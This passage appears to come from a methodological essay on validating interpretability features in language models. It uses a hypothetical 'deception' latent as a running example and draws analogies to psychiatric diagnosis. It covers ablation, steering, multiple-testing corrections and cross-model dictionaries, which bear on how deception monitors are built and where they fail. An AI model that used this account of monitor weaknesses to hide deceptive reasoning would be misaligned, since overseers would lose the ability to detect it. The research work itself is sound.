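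To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that were active together more or less often than their separate frequencies would predict. Grouping latents by how similar their directions were worked poorly. The co-activation method recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and also found a scale for uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. They consider the method a workaround because latents that respond to several things interfere with the grouping.

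The evidence is strongest for obviously continuous or cyclical concepts, because those were the ones chosen for testing. It doesn't show that deception lies on a curve. A concept that does lie on a curve can still be a category, as Wednesday is even though the days of the week form a circle.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey et al., 2026) looked for dense clusters of tokens in nine models. In a typical layer, more than half of the tokens belonged to no cluster, which fits the view that much of what a model represents has no natural boundaries. But a cluster needed at least 50 of the 100,000 tokens sampled, so the tokens for a concept as rare as deception would probably have been counted as noise.

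If latents labeled "evasion", "white lies" and "fraud" cover parts of one scale, the researcher should test and report them as a group, and replace sensitivity and specificity with a measure of how closely the group tracks people's ratings of deceit. A monitor still needs a cut-off, but *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* notes that without a taxon, the choice of cut-off is a matter of convention.

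The convention can still be sensible if it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that missing a deceptive text is 1,000 times as bad as having a person read an honest one. Reading a text is then worthwhile if its chance of being deceptive is above about 0.1%. The latent that was right in 0.9% of its activations is well above that cutoff. If reading an honest text counts as one unit of harm, reading the latent's 10,089 texts does about 10,000 units of harm, and catching 90 deceptions prevents 90,000. If missing a deceptive text were only 50 times as bad, using the same latent at the same threshold would do more harm than it prevented.

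## Testing what a feature causes and predicts

A latent can be active on almost every lie and inactive on almost every near miss without affecting what the model writes. To show that the model uses the feature, a researcher also needs evidence about what follows when the latent is active. Psychiatrists use both how an illness develops and how it responds to treatment as validators of this kind.

### Prognosis and response to treatment

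Prognosis is the expected course and outcome of an illness. If a diagnosis picks out a single condition, people who receive it should have more similar outcomes than other patients do. Today's diagnosis can't be based on next year's symptoms, so a correct forecast is fairly independent evidence for the diagnosis. But very ill people tend to stay ill whatever they have, so a diagnosis has to predict better than a rating of severity does. Similarly, the "deception" latent's activity early in a reply should predict a later false statement better than the topic of the conversation does.

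Response to treatment is often weak evidence for a particular diagnosis, because one class of drug often helps in several disorders. This limits what doctors can infer even though they are changing something instead of waiting. Doctors prescribe selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) for depression, but also for panic disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. The review *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, and serotonin and norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors for anxiety* covers trials of SSRIs and a related class for the last three. Suppose 60% of patients with depression and 50% of patients with panic disorder improve on an SSRI (made-up figures). Improvement then multiplies the odds of depression over panic disorder by only 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2.

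One symptom can also respond to several drugs. According to *How pharmacology can aid in the diagnosis of mental disorders*, antipsychotics generally help with psychotic symptoms whatever the diagnosis, but in major depression antidepressants also help with these symptoms.

A failed treatment isn't strong evidence against a category either. *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder* notes that patients who share a biologically well-defined trait, such as compulsivity, may respond differently to the same drug. *Diagnosis and Classification* (2021) reasonably treats the natural history of an illness as a standard validator but argues that response to treatment shouldn't be required.

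### Steering shows what a direction can do

Steering can show that a direction is able to change a model's output, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but not that the model ordinarily uses that direction. Similarly, aspirin relieves headaches even though a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gives a clear example of steering and ablation producing different results, from a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 numbers. The network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Suppose the first feature of a pair has direction *p*, the second has direction −*p*, and the dictionary has a latent with direction *p*. When the second feature is present, the encoder's dot product is negative, so ReLU sets the latent to zero and ablating it changes nothing. But subtracting *p* from the activation makes the network behave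 as if the second feature were present. The audit found five pairs in which steering through the latent worked but ablating it had exactly no effect.

The problem was rare in a well-trained dictionary. The audit examined 22 features that each had a latent with a closely matching direction. Ablating that latent had no effect for 2 of the 22 features in the well-trained dictionary and 17 of the 22 in a badly trained one. In GPT-2, ablation had no effect for one of the seven concepts with a close match, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

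### Running the interventions

For the "deception" latent, the tests could go as follows.

1. Choose the texts, the outcome and the size of effect that would matter before looking at any results.
2. Ablate the latent on text where it is ordinarily active, and leave the rest of the activation alone.
3. Steer at several strengths, including some within the latent's ordinary range, and in the negative direction.
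4. Measure unintended effects, such as less fluent replies and worse performance on unrelated tasks.
5. Repeat the tests with random directions and with neighboring latents such as "secrecy", using edits of the same size.

The second step requires care because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. Replacing *x* with the SAE's reconstruction would add an error unrelated to deception, so the researcher should subtract only *z* times *d* from *x*, which preserves whatever the SAE did not capture. She can also set the latent to its average value instead of zero, in case zero is unusual for that kind of text.

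The reason for trying several strengths is that a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model. Suppose steering gave these results (all made up), where a strength of 1 is the highest value the latent reaches on ordinary text:

| Strength | Replies with a false statement | Same, random direction | Fluent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 4% | 98% |
| 1 | 24% | 5% | 96% |
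| 5 | 61% | 55% | 40% |

The last row shows the largest effect but is the weakest evidence, because a random direction has nearly as large an effect and most replies are no longer fluent. The rows for 0.5 and 1 are much stronger evidence.

Real models also get worse when steered strongly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering two Gemma models and found that stronger steering always made them worse at following instructions. When steering was applied in earlier layers, the replies expressed the intended concept better as the strength increased, then worse.

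Random directions are an easy control to beat because most of them have little effect on the model's output. Neighboring latents are harder to beat, since the model may well use them for something similar. Directions built from labeled examples set an upper standard, showing how much control is possible when the researcher already knows the relevant concepts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such directions to edit how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For each name, they averaged the activations over sentences in which that name was the right answer and subtracted the average over all sentences. Some SAEs trained on such sentences allowed edits about as effective as those made with these directions. If neither the "deception" latent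 nor a direction built from labeled examples has any effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or task.

### Double dissociation

If ablating a latent labeled "deception" makes a model worse at spotting lies but not at recognizing fiction, the latent may be specific to deception, or spotting lies may be the more fragile skill, which suffers first from any damage. Neuropsychologists have the same difficulty with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first skill but not the second and another injury does the reverse. A difference in fragility can't explain both results, since the more fragile skill would suffer first each time.

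The invented figures below are for two tasks with 500 passages each. In one, the model identifies who is lying in a news report. In the other, it classifies a passage as fact or fiction. The news reports contain no fiction and the other passages contain no deceit, so no single latent can help with both tasks.

| Ablated latent | Spotting lies in news | Recognizing honest fiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92% |
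| "Deception" | 68% | 91% |
| "Fiction" | 89% | 71% |
| Random latent, same size of edit | 89% | 92% |

Ablating "deception" lowers the score on lies by 22 points and the score on fiction by 1, while ablating "fiction" lowers the score on lies by 1 point and the score on fiction by 21. With 500 passages, each percentage has a standard error of at most about 2 points, so the large drops are clear, but the small ones could be chance. If ablating "deception" had lowered the scores to 68% on lies and 70% on fiction, the natural explanation would be general damage to the model.

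This table separates deception from fiction but not from secrecy, which would need a separate table. A simpler check is whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* says that researchers rarely test this.

### Uncertainty and error in real models

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate two properties that usually go together. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B about 7,000 multiple-choice questions and measured uncertainty by how evenly each model spread its probability over the four answers. They kept the most confident and the least confident quarters of the questions. Comparing uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones identified latents for uncertainty, and comparing confident wrong answers with confident correct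 ones identified latents for error. They then ablated latents from each group and tested combined ablations on another 7,000 or so questions. These are the results for Llama:

| More active when the model is | Latents found | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain only | 700 | One latent alone lowered accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Wrong only | 255 | Almost none for 68% of the 137 tested |
| Uncertain and wrong | 102 | Removing 55 together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% |

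The middle row shows that correlation alone doesn't establish that a model uses a latent. Those latents were more active on wrong answers, but removing them one at a time rarely changed anything, possibly because a model spreads such information over many directions. In GPT-2, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that no single latent explained more than 6% of the variance in whether answers were correct, while linear probes explained over 35%. A linear probe is a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labeled examples.

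The evidence for a double dissociation is incomplete, though, because ablating the "wrong only" latents didn't specifically impair any task. These latents may do nothing, or multiple-choice questions may not reveal what they do. The boundaries between the groups are also unstable. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of Llama's "wrong only" latents stayed in that group, and most of the others moved to the mixed one.

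Removing the 55 latents together raised accuracy, but they don't represent all 102, because each had passed a screening test in which removing it alone did not reduce accuracy. Removing random latents that passed the same test left accuracy almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the effect in Llama is specific to the group. In Gemma, however, the gain was 0.2 points, or about 14 questions out of 7,021.

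The study also tested prognosis. Three of the mixed latents in one layer predicted whether Llama's answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Answering only the 53% of questions that looked safest by this measure raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. The spread of the model's answer probabilities predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUC of 0.81, but the latents are available earlier, halfway through the computation.

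### Thousands of tests at once

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested thousands of latents at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. If none of the latents in a dictionary of 16,384 had an effect, about 819 would still test positive. If 100 did have an effect and the test detected 80 of them, the other 16,284 would produce about 814 false positives, so 91% of the apparent discoveries would be wrong.

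The strictest common remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which means accepting only p-values below about 0.000003. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real effects. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results reported. A researcher who chose one latent before testing doesn't need to correct for the rest of the dictionary. But if she tries it at five strengths on four tasks, she has still run 20 tests and should expect one false positive.

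*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) presents a method that controls the false discovery rate and lets researchers stop testing at any time. In an ordinary test, checking the results after every few prompts and stopping once they look significant produces too many false positives. Khera's method instead accumulates evidence in a way that resembles betting.

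In a simple version with made-up numbers, the researcher starts with $1 and, on each prompt, bets 40% of her money that ablation will make the right answer less likely. A correct bet multiplies her money by 1.4, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.6. If ablation is equally likely to help or to hurt, the bets are fair, and the chance that her money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her total, which is called an e-value, as often as she likes.

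When she tests *m* latents at once, she sorts their e-values from largest to smallest and accepts the top *k* if the *k*th is at least

m / (0.05 × k)

With 89 latents, accepting six requires the bets on the sixth to reach 89 / 0.30, or about 297. If ablating a latent hurts performance on 80% of prompts, her bets on it will typically reach that level after about 34 prompts. With 16,384 latents, the bets on the sixth would have to reach about 54,600, so it helps to narrow the list beforehand, using different data.

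Khera applied the method to 89 candidate latents in GPT-2, using the same task as Makelov and colleagues, in which the model chooses between two names. The method accepted six latents, and the published interpretations of five of them fit the task. An older method called knockoffs, which compares each latent with an artificial copy that has no connection to the outcome, accepted none on the same data. On artificial data with known answers, Khera's method made no false discoveries in ten runs and found latents with large effects more often than those with small ones.

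These results are evidence that the six latents matter for the task. They don't show that the other 83 are irrelevant, since weak effects may take more prompts to detect. The method also doesn't test the labels, because a latent can be necessary for choosing a name even if its label is wrong.

### Why discovery scores mislead

Researchers usually find candidate latents by scoring how closely their activity tracks a behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that these scores generally can't determine the effect of an intervention, even with unlimited text. Suppose an activation contains two numbers that are always equal on ordinary text, and later layers respond only to the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More text can't reveal which number affects the output, because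 the two never differ there.

Researchers can settle the question using the model's own weights. A gradient measures how much the output would change if each number in the activation changed slightly, and one backward pass through the model computes the whole gradient. Multiplying the gradient by a planned edit predicts the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues call this prediction the edit's attribution.

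They compared this gradient-based prediction with one from a linear probe fitted to a latent's activity. The experiments used one SAE each for GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks such as recalling capitals, adding numbers and giving antonyms. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test the predictions. The typical attribution was 3 to 5% as large as the effect the probe implied. When ablating a latent changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in 17 to 35%.

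The probe's scores are below the 50% expected from coin tosses partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe used only the final token, where many latents were inactive, so it often predicted no change. The gradient's success is therefore more informative than the size of the gap.

The difference also affected which latents looked important. In 28 comparisons, attribution identified the latent with the strongest steering effect 16 times, a standard discovery score did so three times, and the probe's coefficient did so once. Gradients stayed useful when the steering strength matched a latent's highest observed activity, but at five times that strength, most predictions were off by more than half the actual effect. Researchers can use gradients to choose which latents to ablate with little compute, but they still have to run the ablations.

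A label that predicts activity well isn't a good guide to effects either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by how well labels predicted their latents' activity, and separately by how well the latents steered the models. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, so if no SAEs tie, they agree on the order of about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among the least sparse.

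When Wang and colleagues kept only latents that strongly changed the model's next-token probabilities, the correlation fell to about zero. The selection itself may have caused some of that fall. Height, for example, predicts success less well among professional basketball players than in the general population, because nearly all of the players are tall. The result for all 90 SAEs is better evidence that good labels only weakly predict how well steering works.

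### When simpler methods do better

A latent that is supposed to be useful should be compared with the simplest alternative. AxBench does this for 500 concepts in each of four layers, two from each Gemma model. It scores detection by the AUC for telling texts with a concept from texts without it. For steering, a language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. A zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero.

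| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It beat the SAE latents at both detection and steering. Choosing latents with labeled examples greatly improved detection, which suggests that many of the original labels were poor, but it didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents, so here too a direction's usefulness for detection was a poor guide to its effects.

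Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They made several changes at once:

- They took labels from the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", instead of from a language model.
- They searched for the best matches between latents and tags and kept the top 50, whereas AxBench had started from sampled concepts.
- They dropped latents that had little direct effect on the model's output.
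- They used sparser SAEs and different layers of the larger Gemma model.
- They tried 20 steering strengths for each latent.

On several Stack Exchange forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Removing the requirement for a direct effect changed the results only modestly, and using less sparse SAEs changed them little. The better labels and the selection of latents therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. The choice of steering strength is a less likely explanation than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest. Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one strength for every latent.

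The two results are compatible. A randomly chosen latent with an automatic label usually steers badly, as Jørgensen and Hansen also found when they tested 100 of them. But a large dictionary contains some latents that steer well, and a careful search can find them. Neither result predicts how well the "deception" latent would steer.

Results for detection are similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE latents for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They expected the latents to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. For a fair comparison, they tested whether a researcher who chose the best method on validation data would do better with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, the researcher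 would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. The SAE probes brought no consistent gain in the harder conditions either.

These comparisons matter most for the claim that a latent is a useful summary. They are weaker evidence about whether a feature exists, because a probe fitted to labeled examples can combine everything in a layer that correlates with deceit, including things the model never uses to deceive. Comparisons with prompting are even weaker evidence of existence, because developers train models to follow prompts.

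### What the results permit one to say

| Result | Permitted claim about the "deception" latent |
|---|---|
| Its activity predicts deceit in new text, or later false statements | Correlation: the layer contains information related to deceit |
| Steering changes the output, but ablation at ordinary levels has no detectable effect | The direction can change the output, but nothing shows that the model normally uses it |
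| Ablation at ordinary levels has a larger effect than matched control directions | Use: the model relies on the direction for these texts |
| It shows a double dissociation from each neighboring latent, and steering has the matching effects | Specific role: the direction helps the model handle deceit in these tasks |

A model may use a feature even if ablating it has no detectable effect. Later components may compensate, or a more specific latent such as "phishing" may carry the same information. The test may also be too small to detect the effect. If a model scores 90% on 500 passages and 89% on another 500 after the ablation, the true drop could be nearly 5 points. Researchers who report no effect should therefore report how large an effect they could have missed.

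## Checking a feature against other models and other methods

Ablation can show that one model uses a "deception" feature, but not that other models have it or that a different tool would find it. Psychiatrists look beyond the individual patient for a similar reason. Robins and Guze made family studies one of their five phases because, if an illness is unusually common among patients' relatives, something families share probably contributes to it.

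### What runs in families

In 2009 Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues published a study of two million Swedish families. Full siblings of people with schizophrenia had about nine times the usual risk of schizophrenia. Half-siblings, who share fewer genes, had 2.7 times the usual risk if they were paternal and 3.6 times if they were maternal. By this measure the diagnosis does well, but the full siblings also had nearly four times the usual risk of bipolar disorder. Upbringing doesn't easily explain the overlap, because the biological children of parents with bipolar disorder had a higher risk of schizophrenia even when adoptive families raised them.

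The same overlap appears in studies of DNA. A genetic correlation measures how far the variants that raise the risk of one disorder also raise the risk of another. For schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, it is about 0.7. In a December 2025 paper in *Nature*, Andrew Grotzinger and colleagues analyzed 14 disorders using data from just over a million people with a diagnosis. They found that five factors accounted for about 66% of the disorders' genetic variance, on average.

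| Genetic factor | Main disorders |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and bipolar | Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder |
| Internalizing | Depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder |
| Neurodevelopmental | Autism, ADHD |
| Compulsive | Obsessive-compulsive disorder, anorexia nervosa |
| Substance use | Dependence on alcohol, nicotine, cannabis or opioids |

These factors come from a factor analysis, so each may summarize many small causes, as in Thomson's pool of abilities. Some of the overlap may not be biological. If doctors record some bipolar patients as having schizophrenia, the two groups will share genetic risk for that reason alone. People with different disorders also have children together more often than expected by chance, which can raise the genetic correlation between disorders with separate causes. About a third of the genetic variance lies outside the five factors, so the diagnoses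 aren't interchangeable. Family studies provide good evidence that a diagnosis has heritable causes, but not that its boundaries are in the right place.

If a "deception" latent in one model has a match in a second model, both models probably learned something about deceit. But the match doesn't show that the concept either model uses is deception, rather than secrecy or lying.

### Matching separately trained models

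Two language models trained separately share no weights, but they have usually learned from much of the same text, so similarities between them may come from that text.

Comparing two models is harder than comparing two seeds, because the models' activations may have different lengths and a direction in one model has no meaning in the other. Researchers can match latents by when they are active on the same text. But dictionaries differ between seeds even on one model, so a failed match may come from the dictionaries rather than the models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided this problem by training one dictionary for four models at once, each with about a billion parameters and each from a different developer. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of latents. During training, the four models jointly determine which latents are active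 half the time, and one model picked at random determines them the other half.

When latents were later selected for each model separately, a typical latent's activations correlated at 0.785 between models. This was 1.8 times the correlation for SAEs trained separately and matched afterwards, which implies about 0.44 for those SAEs. Of the 128 latents selected per token for each model, an average of 59 were the same across all four models. The shared dictionary also explained nearly as much of the variance in each model's activations as an SAE trained for that model alone.

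The training rewarded much of this agreement. The loss includes the error in rebuilding one model's activation from another model's code, which pushes the four encoders to choose the same latents at similar strengths. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimizes two of their three measures of agreement. The third, whether a latent means the same thing in each model, is better evidence because the loss has no term for meaning. Labels that were clear in at least one model scored 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four, but only about 17% of the latents had such a label.

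The latents' effects transferred between models less well than their labels did. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each labeled latent was tied to a model's input and to its output, and these scores correlated between models at only 0.52 and 0.48. Some latents that detected particular tokens never steered any of the models. A "deception" latent could be active on the same passages in two models but affect only one model's replies, so a researcher has to repeat the ablations in each model.

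Kim, Mun and Han (2026) report a similar experiment with a similar result in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. They converted each model's activations to a common format and trained one SAE on the converted activations. For any two models, about 24 of the 32 latents active on an input were the same. Two random sets of 32 from the 32,768 latents would almost never share even one. The overlap was just as high for a model left out of the SAE's training, but the conversion is itself learned and may produce some of the agreement. A useful control for both studies would be to attach a model with scrambled weights and measure how much overlap remains.

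### Before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts with the original's weights. Ognev and colleagues attached a chat-trained version of Llama to the dictionary they had trained on base models, without changing its list of latents. The dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations as accurately as an SAE trained for that model. But the chat model got a new encoder and decoder, so the result doesn't show that the old directions would have worked unchanged.

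Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did, so most features should survive it whether or not they matter. The comparison is more informative when fine-tuning changes either the feature or the behavior but not both. Many developers try to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by training them further. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide such knowledge rather than remove it. A model that stops lying after fine-tuning might similarly still have everything it needs to lie. If its "deception" feature persists and steering with it has the same effects as before, the fine-tuning has changed when the model uses the feature without removing it.

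Claims that fine-tuning created a new feature need even more care. Researchers compare a base model with its chat version using crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on both models at once, and some latents seem to belong only to the chat model. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty can make a latent look exclusive to the chat model by shrinking its direction in the base model to zero, even though the base model also has the concept. They recommended a BatchTopK loss, which causes this error less often.

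Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, show when a feature appeared. A dictionary trained on the finished model may fit an early checkpoint badly, so a missing latent could mean only that the feature's direction changed later in training. It is safer to train a new dictionary or probe at each checkpoint and test each one on the same passages. If the "deception" feature appears at about the time the model starts to distinguish lies from honest mistakes, that supports the label. If it appears long before then, when the model can only recognize the word "lied", the early feature needs a different label.

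### Does recurrence show that a feature is real?

Some researchers expect capable models to end up with the same features because the world has a structure that any good predictor must learn. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made this argument in 2024 in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They reasoned that far fewer representations work for thousands of tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. They found that more capable vision models represented images in more similar ways. In language models that predicted text better, the similarities between captions also more closely matched the similarities between the corresponding pictures in vision models. Shared training text can't fully explain that result, because the vision models had learned from images.

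The AI alignment theorist John Wentworth gives a mathematical reason to expect convergence. He defines a natural latent (unrelated to an SAE's latents) as a quantity that can be worked out from any single part of a system and, once known, leaves the parts with no further information about one another. For example, a witness's dishonesty throughout a long trial is a natural latent of the daily transcripts if each transcript contains enough contradictions to reveal it and, once a reader knows about it, Monday's transcript doesn't help predict Tuesday's.

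Any other summary that also makes the days independent of each other must already reveal that the witness is lying. Otherwise, Monday's transcript would reveal it and help to predict Tuesday's. This holds no matter who made the summary or how, so two very different models that both capture everything the days have in common must both contain this fact. Wentworth's standard example is a gas, where energy, volume and the number of particles are nearly all that anyone can use to predict its later behavior.

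This is a strong argument that models will learn the same information, but it doesn't show that they will store it in the same form. One model might represent dishonesty as a single direction and another as a curved shape or a pattern spread over many directions. Real texts also meet the two conditions only roughly, and few lies leave traces on every page.

Critics think the evidence for convergence has a simpler explanation. Most current models have similar designs, and they learn from text and photographs that people made about things at a human scale. Combining every dataset wouldn't remove this bias, because people built the instruments and chose what to record. The gas is also a less pure example than it seems, since describing it by its energy and volume means choosing a scale and ignoring the individual molecules. Researchers may also notice the features that match across models and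 overlook the ones that don't.

Much of this dispute is about whether features reflect something real in the world, but a feature can be real in a model without doing so. If two models have a "deception" feature only because both were trained on the same crime novels, each still has the feature, and its later layers may depend on it. A feature found in only one model may also be real in that model. Shared training text therefore weakens the case that a recurring feature reflects the structure of the world much more than it weakens the case that a particular model has the feature.

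The more serious threat to that claim is a shared method. If deception and secrecy usually occur together in the text, SAEs trained on ten different models could all merge them into one feature. The equivalent of an adoption study would be to train models on texts with little in common, which would separate the influence of the text from that of the method. That would take a lot of compute, and applying a different method to the same model would take less.

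### Separating the trait from the method

Psychologists have a standard design for checking a measure against other methods. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two questionnaires may agree because the same people tend to tick "yes", whatever the questions are about. They proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

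The invented example below measures two traits, deception and fiction, by two methods, SAE latents and linear probes fitted to passages that people have labeled. The correlations are across 2,000 passages. The figures in brackets show reliability, meaning how well a latent agrees with its match from another seed, or how well a probe agrees with one fitted to other passages.

| | Deception, SAE | Fiction, SAE | Deception, probe | Fiction, probe |
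|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, SAE | (0.95) | | | |
| Fiction, SAE | 0.62 | (0.96) | | |
| Deception, probe | 0.41 | 0.10 | (0.94) | |
| Fiction, probe | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.55 | (0.95) |

The two measures of deception correlate at 0.41, well above zero, so they show convergent validity. This correlation also exceeds the 0.10 between deception measured by one method and fiction measured by the other. But the "deception" latent correlates at 0.62 with the "fiction" latent, so it has more in common with another trait measured the same way than with its own trait measured differently. It therefore fails the test of discriminant validity.

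Deception and fiction correlate at only 0.10 when measured by different methods, so the SAE's two latents should also correlate at about 0.10 if the SAE added nothing. They correlate at 0.62, and the extra 0.52 presumably comes from the method. This rough estimate of the method's influence is larger than the 0.41 correlation between the two measures of deception. The high reliabilities don't rule out this influence, because a second seed would reproduce it.

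The SAE may have learned both latents from text full of crime stories, or both may respond to something like dialogue. Either is more likely than the passages themselves mixing deception with fiction, because that would raise the correlation between the traits in every part of the table, including the two cells where it is 0.10. The researcher could look for passages that activate both latents but neither probe, and then correct the label or change the SAE's training text.

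Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as different as possible. A TopK dictionary and one trained with the standard loss are nearly the same method. Probes are more independent because they have no sparsity penalty, but they can detect only what someone thought to label. Two recent approaches differ from SAEs in more interesting ways.

### Neurons instead of a dictionary

The simplest alternative is to go back to the model's own neurons. Researchers largely gave up on neurons because many seemed polysemantic, and superposition was the leading explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that researchers misread the evidence. It reexamines the example from an image model that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata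 helped find the example in 2019 but now thinks that no later neuron uses the combination.

He also retrained the image model, InceptionV1, whose last layer had contained almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger model had several for different kinds. If a lack of space forces networks to mix unrelated things, the small versions should instead have been much harder to interpret.

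For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes most apparent mixtures to neurons that start detecting related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A label written for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next.

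The retraining experiment is good evidence about image models. The percentages for Qwen3 are weaker evidence, because they depend on what counts as one job, and someone looking for a connection between two jobs can usually find one. Cammarata calls the numbers rough and says they change with the thresholds. A fair control would be to ask judges to connect jobs taken at random from different neurons.

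Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's follow-up from November, put the idea to more formal tests. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and asked three things about its neurons:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do only a few neurons matter at a time? | Ablate the weakest 92.2% of activations on every pass | Loss rises by 2.9% |
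| Does a neuron have few roles? | Trace which neurons drive it and which use its output, then group the cases | Most have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest |
| Does a short description predict it? | Have a judge with only the description say whether the neuron is active in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |

Simulating a neuron token by token from its descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by ablating the neuron. AI agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

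Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines in their work on neurons' roles, and the sparsity result shows why this comparison matters. If the neurons were replaced with random mixtures of all of them, the mixtures' values would roughly follow a bell curve. The weakest 92.2% would then carry about 62% of the total squared activation, so removing them should do serious damage. If it does, the 2.9% rise in loss for neurons reflects something special about them, not just that small numbers matter less than large ones.

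The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy contrast. Even an inaccurate description such as "crime fiction" would distinguish passages about lies from random text quite well. Neuron descriptions need to be tested on near misses, just as SAE labels do.

In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that interpretability is most needed where models behave unexpectedly, and asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Asking for these tests is reasonable, because someone monitoring a model for deception can't assume that the worrying conversations will resemble ordinary web text. The reply also suggests a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behavior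 better than just reading the prompt does.

Other work from the same month supports part of Goodfire's argument. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel writer. It looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but it adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

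*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image model from 2012, in which neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components did. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to its architecture, but testing that would require retraining the model.

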